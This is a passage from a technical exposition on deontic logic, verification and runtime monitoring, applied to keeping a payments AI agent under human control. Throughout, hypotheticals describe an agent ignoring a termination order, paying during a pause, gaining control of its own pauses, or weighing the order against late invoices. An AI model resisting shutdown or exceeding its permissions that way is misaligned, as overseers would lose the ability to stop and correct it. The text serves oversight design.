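For the termination order, the company could rank the possibilities from best to worst as follows:

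1. The agent halts and does not page.
2. The agent halts and pages.
3. The agent runs on and pages.
4. The agent runs on and does not page.

The conditional obligation O(ψ/φ), which Dong and Roy also use, is true if ψ is true in all the best worlds where φ is true. The first three sentences become O(halted/⊤), O(¬paged/halted) and O(paged/¬halted), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. All three are true under this ranking, they remain consistent when ¬halted is added, and none follows from the rest. Forrester's case needs only three levels, from best to worst: not running, running read-only, and running with full access. O(¬running/⊤) and O(readOnly/running) are then both true.

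The drawback is that O(paged/¬halted) and ¬halted do not yield O(paged/⊤). The best world overall contains no page, so the unconditional duty is still not to page. The original duty to halt also still holds unconditionally. Conditional on running on, the agent ought to page, but it no longer has a duty to halt, because the best worlds where it runs on are all worlds where it runs on, which makes O(¬halted/¬halted) true.

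José Carmo and Andrew Jones addressed this in 2002 by deriving two kinds of unconditional duty from the conditional ones. An *ideal* duty depends on what is unalterable whatever the parties decide, and an *actual* duty depends on what is unalterable given what they have decided. Suppose the agent has decided to keep running, though it could have decided to halt, and can still choose whether to page. In Carmo and Jones's logic, it then has an ideal duty to halt without paging and an actual duty to page. These duties do not conflict because they are expressed with different operators.

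The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action. No agent can follow both, since one requires a page and the other excludes it. This is a serious problem for an oversight rule, because if actual duties guide the agent, it replaces its duty to halt with a duty to page by deciding to ignore a termination order. The safety officer would want the duty to halt to guide the agent for as long as halting is physically possible, whatever the agent has decided.

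*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) makes a similar division. A duty can be derived only if it is consistent with the assumed facts. The fallback duty therefore follows once the breach is assumed, while the original duty follows only when no facts are assumed. In the paper's example, a manager who has not reviewed the budget ought not to submit it, though her duty to review it can still be derived when no facts are assumed.

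Claßen and Delgrande use rules to rank the situations an agent can reach, and the agent plans towards the best of them. The rules have the form δ ⇒ γ, meaning that an agent committed to the course of action δ ought to follow γ. An action can also have *aspects*, such as "gently", and adding an aspect gives a more specific case of the same action. Running read-only is thus a special case of running, and the rule run ⇒ run read-only compares the ways of running without requiring the agent to run.

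### A violation marker for each norm

Meyer, Dignum and Wieringa used the order of actions to distinguish three versions of Chisholm's set. In the *forward* version the second action comes after the first, in the *parallel* version they happen together, and in the *backward* version the second comes before the first. All three need a separate violation marker for each norm. Let V_halt mean that the agent has failed to halt, V_quiet that it has paged unnecessarily, and V_page that it has failed to page when it should have. The rules are then as follows.

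| Version | Duty to halt | No needless page | Fallback duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | [−halt]V_halt | [halt][page]V_quiet | [−halt][−page]V_page |
| parallel | [−halt]V_halt | [halt & page]V_quiet | [−halt & −page]V_page |
| backward | [page][−halt]V_halt and [−page][−halt]V_halt | [page][halt]V_quiet | [−page][−halt]V_page |

The forward version suits a policy that gives the agent one step to halt and, if it fails to, requires it to page in the next step. After a failure to halt, V_halt is true and so is [−page]V_page, which expresses a duty to page. A single marker could not express this policy. If the marker stayed true after the failure to halt, paging and not paging would both lead to a violation. If paging cleared the marker, the record would look as if the agent had obeyed the stop order.

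Meyer concedes that the fourth sentence, that the agent does not halt, has no translation. Dynamic logic can express what would follow if an action occurred, but not that it does occur. In the forward version this matters little, since V_halt records the failure afterwards. But the table's first formula gives the agent a duty to halt only in the state where the order arrives. If the company wants that duty to continue after the first breach, it has to apply the formula in every state where the agent is running under a termination order.

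The parallel version covers Forrester's paradox. The rules are [run]V_halt and [run & −readOnly]V_write, where V_write marks running with full access. An agent that runs read-only triggers the first marker, and an agent that runs with full access triggers both. No duty to run follows, so the prohibition on running survives. However, the fallback duty to run read-only can never be derived on its own, because the agent is never at a point where it has already run but can still choose how. The markers therefore only show that running with full access is a worse way to disobey than running read-only.

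In the backward version, the page is a warning. An agent that will be unable to halt in time must page before the breach occurs, so it has to predict its own failure. If it pages and then finds that it can halt after all, halting makes the page needless and running on disobeys the order, so it commits a violation either way. The duty to halt still applies, and the separate markers let the company rank a needless page as the lesser violation. But a specifier who can choose should prefer the forward version, which does not depend on the agent's predictions.

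### Creating, keeping, avoiding and removing a violation

The comparison of violations before and after an action, which Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa introduced in 1994, also works better with a marker for each norm. Meyer gives four formulas for it:

| Formula | Effect of α | Status of α |
|---|---|---|
| ¬V ∧ [α]V | creates a violation | forbidden, a deterioration |
| ¬V ∧ [α]¬V | avoids a violation | permitted, indifferent |
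| V ∧ [α]V | keeps a violation | forbidden, indifferent |
| V ∧ [α]¬V | removes a violation | permitted, an improvement |

Suppose V_halt is true whenever the agent runs under a termination order, and the agent has just ignored the order for one step. V_halt is now true, and V_page is still false because the page is not due until the next step. The agent has four options.

| Next step | V_halt | V_page |
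|---|---|---|
| halt and page | removed | avoided |
| halt without paging | removed | created |
| run on and page | kept | avoided |
| run on without paging | kept | created |

The fallback duty is derivable here because failing to page creates a new violation. The original duty to halt also remains, since halting is an improvement and running on is still forbidden. With a single marker that was true whenever either of these was true, every option but the first would be labelled "keeps a violation", so an agent that had decided to run on would have no reason to page.

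This approach treats continued disobedience too lightly. Running for another hour only keeps V_halt true, so it counts as indifferent, just like running for another second. The company could address this by adding a new marker for each payment the agent makes under a termination order.

### Chains of reparation

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, combine a duty and its fallback into a single norm. The symbol ⊗, to which Governatori later gave a temporal reading, comes from this logic. The norm

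ordered ⊢ halted ⊗ paged

means that after a termination order the agent ought to halt, and that if it does not, paging repairs the violation. Chains can be longer, with each item repairing a failure of all the items before it. The order matters, so the chain differs from "halt or page".

If the company's policy contains ordered ⊢ halted and ordered, ¬halted ⊢ paged, a rule of the logic combines them into the chain, which replaces both, so the company does not have to write the chain itself. The remaining norm is ordered, halted ⊢ ¬paged. A situation is *ideal* with respect to a norm if it does not violate the norm, *sub-ideal* if it violates the main duty but fulfils a reparation, and *non-ideal* if it violates the main duty and every reparation. Under a whole policy, a situation gets the worst classification it has under any of the norms.

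Once the agent has failed to halt, the logic derives its current duties from the smallest additions that make the situation at least sub-ideal. Here the only such addition is *paged*, so the fallback duty is derivable. Governatori and Rotolo insist that a violation does not cancel or override the original duty, which stays at the head of the chain. However, it is no longer among the agent's current duties, because *halted* would contradict the fact that the agent has not halted.

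Applied to the termination order, the verdicts differ from the ranking of worlds in one important place.

| What the agent does | Rank | Verdict with the chain |
|---|---|---|
| halts and does not page | 1 | ideal |
| halts and pages | 2 | non-ideal |
| runs on and pages | 3 | sub-ideal |
| runs on and does not page | 4 | non-ideal |

An agent that obeys the order but pages without need gets a worse verdict than one that disobeys and pages, because the rule against needless pages has no reparation. The company could add one, such as a message telling the engineer that the page was a false alarm, but this would only make the two agents equal. Governatori and Rotolo acknowledge that their definitions do not measure degrees of ideality and leave this for later work.

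The rule that builds chains also defines reparation rather broadly, because it combines a duty with any norm that applies when the duty is broken. Even if the policy merely required an agent that has not halted to keep its logs, keeping the logs would count as repairing the failure to halt. A specifier should check each chain that the software derives.

Chains can express a distinction that plain English tends to blur. Under halted ⊗ paged ⊗ readOnly, an agent that fails to halt must page, and its duty to run read-only arises only if it fails to page. Under two separate chains, halted ⊗ paged and halted ⊗ readOnly, it must do both, which is safer. Forrester's paradox does not arise in either case, since the logic's language cannot express that running read-only entails running. Lang later proved, in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, that a substantial part of the logic of these chains can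 be translated into classical modal logic.

### The pragmatic oddity

The consistent translation with halted → O(¬paged) still implies something strange. In standard deontic logic, O(halted) and O(paged) imply O(halted ∧ paged), so the agent ought both to halt and to page the engineer because it has not halted. Philosophers call this the *pragmatic oddity*. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you ought to keep your promise to a friend and apologise for not keeping it.

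How odd this is depends on timing and on what the page is for. If the agent ignored the order for a minute and can still halt, it makes sense for it to halt now and also report the delay. But if the page serves only to bring the engineer to the switch, an agent that halts late should not wake him. In the table of next steps above, halting without paging creates a violation. That is right if the page is a report, but if it is a call for help, the company should make the duty to page lapse when the agent halts.

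Of the other solutions, Carmo and Jones's avoids the oddity by giving the two duties different operators. The chains avoid it by dropping the original duty from the list of what to do next. Giving each duty its own marker avoids it because no single norm then requires both acts, though an agent that is late to halt may well owe both. For a stop order, it seems better to accept that the agent owes both than to drop the duty to halt from the list.

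### An agent that never received the order

The cases so far assume that the agent knows about the order, but the network could fail and the order might never arrive. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) allows a norm to depend on what an agent believes. The explicit norm **O**(ω|φ) makes ω obligatory given φ, so if φ is true, the unconditional duty Oω follows. A duty can apply only to a single proposition or to another norm, so O(halted ∧ paged) is not a formula, and a duty to do something that is also forbidden does not produce a contradiction.

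The rule **O**(halted|ordered) requires an agent to halt when ordered, and **O**(paged|ordered ∧ ¬halted) requires it to send a page if it has been ordered to halt and has not. From these rules it follows that an agent that keeps running after a stop order must send a page and must still halt.

The logic also has an operator B for "the agent believes that". Beliefs must be consistent, and the agent knows what it does and does not believe. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's example, an autonomous car has to move right for an emergency vehicle when there may be a cyclist on that side. The rule "don't move right if you believe there is a cyclist" has the condition B(cyclist), while "don't move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist" has the condition ¬B(¬cyclist). Only the second rule protects a cyclist whom the car's sensors have failed to confirm.

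A stop order can depend on belief in the same way. In the table, the officer has ordered termination, but the order has not reached the agent.

| Norm | The agent believes there is no order | The agent has no belief either way |
|---|---|---|
| halt if there is an order | a duty the agent is unaware of | a duty the agent cannot be sure of |
| halt if you believe there is an order | no duty | no duty |
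| halt if you cannot rule out an order | no duty | a duty the agent can recognise |

An agent can avoid the duty under the second norm, but not under the third, by never reading its messages. The logic cannot express a duty to have a belief, so the company would also need a norm that requires an act, such as checking for messages every few seconds.

The third norm, however, might forbid all work if taken literally. Messages take time to arrive, so the agent can never rule out an order that the officer sent a moment ago. The company has to specify when the agent may conclude that there is no order. For example, the officer's console could send an all-clear signal every ten seconds, and the agent would have to halt if one did not arrive.

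Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and define the best decision as the one with the lowest total weight of violations. This total can be *objective*, based on the facts, or *subjective*, based on the worst case compatible with the agent's beliefs. Suppose failing to halt has weight 5, paying an invoice late has weight 2, and halting would make one invoice late. Under the first norm in the table, if an agent has no belief about whether there is an order, carrying on could add 5 and halting would add 2, so it halts. An agent that wrongly believes there is no order expects carrying on to add 0 and halting to add 2, so it carries on, although halting is objectively better.

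The two totals agree if the agent's beliefs determine which norms apply and are correct. The mistaken agent fails the second condition, but it does not break the third norm, because it believed it could rule out an order. The company probably needs both norms, the third to guide the agent and the first to record that an order went unfulfilled.

Fallback duties do not help when the agent has not received the stop order, because it will not know to page the engineer either. Someone else should therefore also have a duty to page. For instance, the safety officer could be required to page the engineer if the console does not receive an acknowledgement within a few seconds. This would also help when an agent deliberately ignores the order, since it may ignore its fallback duties too.

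### Whether a fallback duty licenses the breach

The policy "Halt, and if you do not halt, page the engineer" may sound like it offers the agent a choice. Governatori and Rotolo come close to accepting this reading. They write that, for the person bound by it, a norm with a sanction can mean "do x or you will be sanctioned", and even the second option can be acceptable. Their definitions partly reflect this view, since before the agent has done anything, both halting without a page and running on with a page count as ways of meeting the policy. Selecting the ideal one takes a further step. Software that accepted every sub-ideal outcome would let the agent choose whether to obey the safety officer.

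They also suggest a possible extension in which a chain A ⊗ B implies that B is permitted once A has failed. This is harmless when B is a page. In Forrester's case, it would permit a running agent to run read-only, and so to keep running in that way. With separate markers, this permission does not follow, because running read-only still makes V_halt true.

In the other logics, a fallback duty doesn't give permission to ignore a stop order either. In the logic that ranks worlds, the duty to page if the system has not halted, O(paged/¬halted), is compatible with an unconditional duty to halt and does not weaken it. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, violating both duties always carries a larger penalty than violating only the first, whatever positive weights they have. Adding a fallback duty can therefore increase the penalty for ignoring an order but cannot reduce it.

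The penalty for ignoring the order may still be too low. Suppose halting would make three invoices late, each with a weight of 2. Halting then carries a penalty of 6, while running on and paging carries a penalty of 5, so the agent's best decision is to ignore the order. If the company deleted the fallback duty to page, running on would still carry a penalty of 5, and the agent would no longer have a reason to page. The company should instead give the duty to halt more weight than the combined weight of all the duties that halting could break.

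Leaving out fallback duties also carries risks. Without them, a specification treats every way of continuing after a stop order as equally non-ideal, so it gives an agent that has already disobeyed no further reason to avoid, for example, emptying a bank account. An agent may also fail to halt because of a fault rather than a decision, and it then needs to know what to do next.

What the fallback duty requires matters more than whether there is one. Paging the engineer helps people regain control, and running read-only limits the damage while they try. A duty to send the safety officer a written explanation would do neither, and an agent could easily fulfil it while continuing to pay invoices. If the company wants an explanation, it should require one in addition to paging the engineer, and V_halt should stay true until the agent has actually halted.

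## What a computer can decide about a specification

Some faults in a policy, like the contradiction in Chisholm's example, appear only after a breach. Software can search for them before the policy comes into force. How much it can decide depends on the language the policy is written in and on which of five questions the company asks.

| Question | In the payments example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
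| Are the rules consistent? | can all the rules be true after the agent has ignored a stop order? | satisfiability |
| Does a right follow from them? | may the operator pause the agent without deleting the logs? | validity |
| Does a given model of a system satisfy them? | in this diagram of the payment software, does every pause take effect? | model checking |
| Can a party ever acquire a right? | can the agent come to control *paused*? | leakage |
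| Will a given program always comply? | will this agent, as written, never pay during a pause? | program verification |

A program that tests whether rules are consistent (satisfiability) can also test whether a right follows from them (validity), because the right follows if the rules and the right's negation are inconsistent. The company should first test the rules by themselves, because everything follows from an inconsistent policy. It should then add a breach, such as ¬halted, and test again.

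A consistent specification can still be impossible to comply with. The rules [pay]V and [−pay]V are consistent, although paying and not paying both lead to a violation. A better test is to add a formula stating that some available step leads to no violation, then check whether the specification is still consistent.

### Decidability and complexity

A type of yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some program answers every instance correctly in finite time. Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how the time or memory needed for the hardest instances grows with the length of the input, n.

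- *Polynomial time*: the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.
- *NP*: a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take longer.
- *Polynomial space*: the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The program can reuse its memory, so it may still run for an exponentially long time.
- *Exponential time*: the time grows no faster than 2 to some power of n.
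- *Nondeterministic exponential time*: a program can check a proposed solution in exponential time.
- *Double exponential time*: the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Each class includes all the problems in the classes above it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates efficiently into it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

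| Question | Language or system | Answer | Feature responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfiability | Castro and Maibaum's logic | polynomial space | actions combine within a step and never repeat |
| satisfiability | propositional dynamic logic | exponential time, complete | actions can repeat |
| satisfiability | the same, with negated basic actions | exponential time, complete | formulas can equate single actions only |
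| satisfiability | the same, with joint execution of whole programs | double exponential time, complete | some formulas have only infinite models |
| satisfiability | the same, with negation of any action | undecidable | formulas can equate sequences of actions |
| satisfiability | STIT, one party | NP, complete | one party's choices need only a small model |
| satisfiability | STIT, two or more parties | nondeterministic exponential time, complete | every combination of choices must be possible |
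| satisfiability | STIT with all groups, three or more parties | undecidable | every set of parties counts as a group |
| satisfiability | Rong and Ding's logic | decidable | the only group is everyone |
| satisfiability and model checking | the logic of delegation | polynomial space, complete | the parties and propositions are fixed |
| model checking | dynamic logic with joint execution and full negation | polynomial time | the model lists its states |
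| leakage | access control in general | undecidable | commands can create new parties |
| leakage | access control without creation | polynomial space, complete | the number of situations is finite |
| leakage | access control with one operation per command | NP, complete | a leak never needs a long sequence of commands |
| program verification | arbitrary programs | undecidable | a program can carry out any computation |

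None of these results assumes the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture that a basic satisfiability problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Many finer lower bounds did, such as bounds on how many steps a particular NP-complete problem must take. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, so those bounds are no longer supported. Problems that were NP-complete before the refutation still are, though they may have faster algorithms than people expected. Problems that are complete for exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

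### Searching for a counterexample

To find out whether a formula is always true, a program using Castro and Maibaum's method assumes that it is false and works out the consequences. It stores them in a *tableau*, a tree whose branches are different attempts to build a counterexample. Each entry has a label listing the atomic actions that lead to the state it describes. The main rules are:

- "A and B" puts both A and B on the branch, and "A or B" splits it.
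- ⟨α⟩φ, P_w(α) and ¬P(α) are about *some* way of doing α. Each splits the branch into one branch for every atomic action that counts as α.
- [α]φ, P(α) and ¬P_w(α) are about *every* way of doing α. They add information about atomic actions that are already on the branch.

A branch closes when it contains a contradiction. If all the branches close, the formula has no counterexample and is therefore valid.

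Suppose the policy contains P_w(pause), and the company wants to know whether P_w(pause ⊓ −delete) follows. With *pause* and *delete* as the only basic actions, the search goes like this:

1. Assume P_w(pause) and ¬P_w(pause ⊓ −delete).
2. P_w(pause) creates two branches. On one, pausing without deleting the logs is permitted, and on the other, pausing while deleting them is.
3. The branch for pausing without deleting contradicts the assumption, so it closes.
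4. The other branch stays open.

The right does not follow, because the open branch describes a policy under which the operator may pause the agent only if she also deletes the logs. Adding F(delete) closes that branch, so the right then follows.

The number of atomic actions can grow exponentially with the number of basic actions. In Castro and Maibaum's models, at least one basic action must happen at each step, so the seven act types of the payments example give up to 2⁷ − 1 = 127 atomic actions. If the specification must also record which of the five parties performs each act, there are 35 basic actions and up to about 34 billion (2³⁵ − 1) atomic actions.

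The program can avoid listing every atomic action by writing each one it needs as a string of 35 bits, one for each basic action. A branch needs a new string only for a formula about *some* way of acting, so the number of strings never exceeds the length of the formula being checked. The program works through one branch at a time and erases it before starting the next, which may take a very long time but needs little memory. An earlier version of the method added an entry for every atomic action that a strong permission covers. With 35 basic actions, a single permission to pause would have added about 17 billion entries to a branch.

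The company can also check whether a conclusion will still hold when the agent gets new tools. Castro and Maibaum count the formulas about *some* way of acting that occur at the same depth in the negated formula, and prove that checking with that many unnamed actions added is enough. For example, the inference from P_w(pause ⊓ −delete) to P(pause ⊓ −delete) fails once there is a third basic action. Its negation contains two such formulas, so a search with two extra actions will find a counterexample.

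Castro and Maibaum's result concerns the truth of a formula in one state, but a policy has to hold in every state. This makes little difference for the payments policy. None of its rules contains a box, and a question with three nested boxes involves only states up to three steps ahead, so the program can add a copy of the policy for each of those steps. If the rules contained boxes, each copy would impose conditions on later states, and the check could take exponential time.

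### Repetition, negation and joint execution

Castro and Maibaum's language has no operator for repetition, so it cannot express that no series of payments, however long, lifts a pause. Propositional dynamic logic has such an operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple way of deciding whether a formula of this logic is satisfiable. One search goes through all possible proofs for a proof of the formula's negation, while another goes through all finite models for one that makes the formula true. One of the searches must succeed, because every satisfiable formula has a finite model. Some such model is at most exponential in size, so the search through the models can stop there. Fischer and Ladner proved that deciding the hardest formulas takes exponential time, and Pratt later found a method that takes no more than that.

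A specifier who uses Meyer's definition of obligation also needs negated actions, since O(α) is [−α]V. If −α links every pair of states that α does not, the logic becomes undecidable. Lutz and Walther (2004), in *PDL with negation of atomic programs*, give a short proof. Negation makes it possible to state that two sequences of actions u and v always lead to the same states:

[u ∩ −v]⊥ ∧ [v ∩ −u]⊥,

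where ∩ is joint execution. It also makes it possible to require this everywhere, because *a* and −*a* between them link every state to every other. One formula can therefore contain a list of equations, such as "pausing and then notifying is the same as notifying and then pausing", and be satisfiable exactly when some further equation does not follow from the list. Mathematicians call this the word problem for semigroups, and no program can solve all its instances.

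Lutz and Walther prove that the logic is decidable again if only basic actions can be negated. Formulas can then equate two basic actions but not two sequences, and satisfiability is no harder than in ordinary dynamic logic. The restriction limits a specifier very little. For example, Meyer's law for sequences splits a duty to suspend work and then notify the operator into two duties, each of which negates one basic action. But Lutz and Walther's negation still has the breadth that Broersen objected to, because −*notify* leads to states that no action can reach.

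Joint execution of whole programs also makes formulas much harder to decide. Ryszard Danecki showed in 1984 that dynamic logic with this operator is decidable in double exponential time, and Lange and Lutz proved in *2-EXPTIME Lower Bounds for Propositional Dynamic Logics with Intersection* (2005) that the hardest formulas need that long. With joint execution, one can state that the agent can always make another payment and that no series of payments leads back to an earlier state. Both conditions can hold together only in an infinite model, so a search through finite models would never find one that satisfies them. Without repetition or tests, deciding a formula needs only polynomial space.

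Reasoning about actions becomes undecidable when each action has only one possible result. *Well structured program equivalence is highly undecidable* (2011) explains that joint execution can then express that two programs give the same result. The problem remains undecidable even for programs built only from "if" and "while". *Undecidability of the Emptiness Problem of Deterministic Propositional While Programs* (2025) shows that no general method can decide whether such a program can finish if it can test whether a subprogram returns to its starting state. This holds even with two basic actions and one basic test.

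Two-person approval does not require this kind of joint execution, because both signatures can happen in a single step. Castro and Maibaum's ⊓ combines acts within a step and does not compare the results of whole programs. A company that also needs repetition could name each of the 127 combinations of acts and use ordinary dynamic logic, but this would be impractical with 34 billion combinations.

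### The number of parties

In STIT logic without time, the difficulty of deciding satisfiability depends on the number of parties. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) proves that the problem is NP-complete with one party, as in the simple modal logic S5, and complete for nondeterministic exponential time with two or more. Independence is a large part of the reason. The choices of two parties form a grid, like the table of the agent's payment and the approver's veto, and independence requires every cell to contain a possible history. A short formula can force this grid to be exponentially large.

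Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that adding operators for groups makes the logic undecidable. They translate formulas from a logic whose models are multidimensional grids. The operator for "everyone except the approver" fixes the other parties' choices and varies only the approver's, which amounts to moving along one dimension of the grid. Three parties give three such dimensions, which is enough to make the logic undecidable.

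A company rarely needs an operator for every possible group. Five parties can form 31 groups, but the payments example needs perhaps one pair, the approver and the finance director. In *Fixing Group STIT*, Khaitovich (2023) reports that the logic has decidable versions if the specifier allows only a suitably small collection of groups. He also doubts that every set of people is a group in any interesting sense, so naming only the groups that act together seems sensible even apart from decidability.

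Rong and Ding's logic has operators only for individual parties and for all parties together, and they prove it decidable even with time and duties included. They start by collecting the smaller formulas that affect whether a given formula is true. They then merge any two states that agree on these smaller formulas and whose alternatives at the same moment show the same combinations of true and false formulas. The merged model has a finite maximum size, so a program can check every model up to that size.

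With ten relevant formulas, that maximum is already more than 2¹⁰²⁴ states. Rong and Ding call the resulting bound on memory very rough and expect double exponential time to be enough, as it is for a similar logic without duties or the operator for everyone. Their proof shows that a computer can in principle check the company's veto protocol, but a usable tool would need a different algorithm.

### Checking one model

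The company often has a model of its payment system and only needs to know whether the rules are true in that model. Checking this is much easier than deciding satisfiability. *Model Checking Propositional Dynamic Logic with All Extras* (Lange, 2005) gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time even when the logic includes joint execution and negation of any action.

The algorithm represents each basic action as a matrix of 0s and 1s, with a row and a column for every state. A 1 means that the action can lead from the row's state to the column's. Each way of combining actions becomes a simple calculation:

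- A choice has a 1 wherever either matrix does, and a joint action has one wherever both do.
- Negation swaps the 0s and 1s.
- A sequence is a matrix product.
- For repetition, the algorithm works out which states are reachable in any number of steps.

To check running → ⟨pause⟩⊤, for example, the computer looks for a running state whose row in the matrix for *pause* contains no 1. In any such state, the operator cannot pause the agent.

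An undecidable logic can therefore still be useful for checking a particular design. The practical limit is the number of states, which doubles with every independent proposition. A system with 20 yes-or-no propositions can have about a million states, and each matrix then has about a trillion entries. The result also applies only to the model. If the engineer has left out a second route to the bank, the software may confirm that the agent cannot make payments during a pause, even though the real agent still can.

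### Whether a right can leak

In the logic of delegation, the formula [grant\*]¬controls(agent, paused) states that the agent can never acquire control of its own pauses. *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues, 2014) proves that deciding such formulas needs only polynomial space. Van der Hoek and colleagues had announced the same result, but their argument proved only an exponential bound on time. An earlier paper had claimed that the exact complexity was exponential time. One member of Balbiani's team found the error by running a small game through a model checker.

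The algorithm saves memory by splitting long chains of transfers in half. To check whether control can pass from one arrangement to another in a given number of steps, it tries each possible arrangement as the midpoint and checks the two halves separately, reusing the same memory. With five parties and 20 rights, there are 5²⁰ arrangements, or about 95 trillion. No chain needs more steps than that, so 47 halvings are enough to reduce any chain to single transfers. Trying all the midpoints could still take far too long, but the company would usually have only a few allowed transfers to consider.

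This works because the parties are fixed in advance. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied access control systems in which new parties can appear. Their model is a table with a row for each party and a column for each party or resource. Each cell lists the rights that the row's party has over the column's party or resource. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a series of operations, each of which adds or removes a right or creates or deletes a party or resource. A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not already contain it.

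Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can decide every question about leaks. Their proof uses Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer with an unlimited memory tape:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a party, and an ownership right links it to the next square.
2. Other rights record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its internal state.
3. Each instruction becomes a command, and the machine obtains more tape by creating a party.
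4. One particular right appears if and only if the machine halts.

A program that could decide every leakage question could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

They also found two decidable cases. If no command creates anything, there are only finitely many possible tables, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. If each command carries out a single operation, the problem is NP-complete. Commands test only for the presence of rights, so removing a right never helps to cause a leak, and a shortest leak needs few steps. Harrison and Ruzzo proved in 1978 that when commands can carry out several operations, the problem remains undecidable even if removal is banned, though it becomes decidable if each command also tests for at most one right.

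An agent that can start helper agents may fall outside both of the 1976 cases, because starting a helper and giving it the right to pay takes two operations, creating a party and adding a right. The company can restore decidability by limiting the number of helpers, for example to 20 slots that the agent reuses. Even without such a limit, the company might be able to prove that its own policy has no leaks, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every policy.

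### Whether a program will comply

Even if a policy is written in a decidable logic, it may be impossible to decide whether a program obeys it. A satisfiability checker searches for models of a formula, and the limits of the language keep that search manageable, but a program's behaviour has no such limits. Suppose the policy forbids an agent from making payments while it is paused. The agent pays invoices correctly while running another program in the background, one step at a time, and if that program ever halts, the agent makes a payment during the next pause. If the operator keeps pausing the agent from time to time, the agent always complies if and only if the other program never halts. A general test for compliance with even this simple rule would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

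Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves a general version. He represents a standard of behaviour as a set of acceptable histories, each listing an agent's actions and inputs. The standard must exclude some histories, and it must leave the agent an acceptable action whatever input comes next, so some programs satisfy it and others do not. Whether a program satisfies it depends only on what the program does. *Rice's theorem* covers every such property, so no program can decide, for every program, whether it satisfies the standard.

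Real computers have finite memories, so model checking could in principle settle the matter. But a gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible contents, too many to check one by one.

Jilk stresses that developers can still prove that a particular agent complies. The easiest case is an agent that never does anything. He expected such proofs to be very laborious for a general-purpose agent. Developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and a proof about an agent that learns has to cover everything it might learn. These objections concern effort, so better tools for finding proofs can weaken them. The company can also reduce the amount of code that needs a proof. If a small, separate program passes on a payment only when the policy allows it, and the agent has no other route to the bank, the proof has to cover only that program and the connection.

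Some rules are undecidable even for a checker that examines one action at a time. Jilk's example is an agent that creates a successor. Suppose the policy forbids the payments agent from starting any program that would ever break the policy. To apply it, the checker would have to predict the new program's behaviour in every situation, which no program can do in general. The company could instead forbid the agent from starting any program whose payments do not go through the same checker. This excludes some harmless programs, but software can check the new program's connections when it starts.

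## Monitoring norms while an agent runs

A *norm monitor* is a program that reads events while the agent runs, tracks which norms are in force, and reports or blocks violations. It might be the program that passes payments to the bank, or it might only read the agent's log. A monitor doesn't have to predict everything an agent could do, so it avoids most of the difficulties of verifying a program in advance. However, it can respond only to events it can observe.

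### What a monitor does with each event

A typical monitor handles each event in four steps:

1. It records the act, who performed it, the time, and details such as the amount and the payee.
2. It checks the event against the norms in force at that moment.
3. It updates the norms. For example, a pause order adds a ban on payments, and a resumption removes it.
4. It responds to any violation.

There are four main kinds of response, and each needs something from the surrounding system.

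| Response | In the payments example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| block | refuse a payment during a pause | every payment passes through the monitor first |
| sanction | withdraw the agent's permission to make large payments | the agent has something to lose |
| repair | ask the bank to recall the money | the breach is reversible |
| escalate | alert the safety officer | someone is available and able to act |

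A fine has little effect on a program, but losing a permission or a power limits what it can do next. *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies* (Artikis, Sergot and Pitt) gives the example of an auction house that punishes bidders who bid out of turn by removing their power to enter other auctions.

### Six events in the payments example

Suppose the company's policy contains these rules:

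- During a pause, the agent must not pay anyone.
- Before any payment over €10,000, the agent must notify the approver and wait 60 seconds. If he vetoes the payment in that time, the agent must never make it.
- If the agent pays someone during a pause, it must notify the operator within 20 seconds.

A monitor that can read events but not block them might record the following run.

| Second | Event | Change in the norms | Violation | Response |
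|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the user starts the task | the agent may pay invoices up to €10,000 | none | none |
| 10 | the agent notifies the approver of a €24,000 payment | he may veto it until second 70, and the agent must wait until then | none | none |
| 20 | the operator pauses the agent | the agent must not pay anyone until she resumes the task | none | none |
| 25 | the agent pays an €8,000 invoice | the agent must notify the operator by second 45 | payment during a pause | ask the bank to recall the money |
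| 40 | the approver vetoes the €24,000 payment | the agent must never make that payment | none | none |
| 45 | the deadline for notifying the operator passes | the duty to notify her ends | no notice | alert the safety officer |

No one acts at second 45, so the monitor needs a clock that generates its own events. Without one, it would not detect the missing notice until someone next acted.

The monitor also has to store the two bans separately. If the operator resumes the task at second 60, only the ban from the pause ends. The agent would therefore still break a rule by paying the €24,000 invoice at second 80, even though the 60-second wait is over, and a monitor with a single "stopped" flag would miss the violation.

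The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot published in 1986, can compute such a table. Its central principle is that a fact holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event has terminated it since. Artikis and colleagues use it to track powers, permissions, duties and sanctions. In a simplified version of their notation, with pow for a power and obl for a duty, some of the payments rules are:

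- initiates(x:pause, paused, t) if holdsAt(pow(x, pause), t)
- terminates(x:resume, paused, t) if holdsAt(pow(x, resume), t)
- initiates(agent:pay, obl(agent, notify), t) if holdsAt(paused, t)
- initiates(deadline, sanctioned(agent), t) if holdsAt(obl(agent, notify), t)

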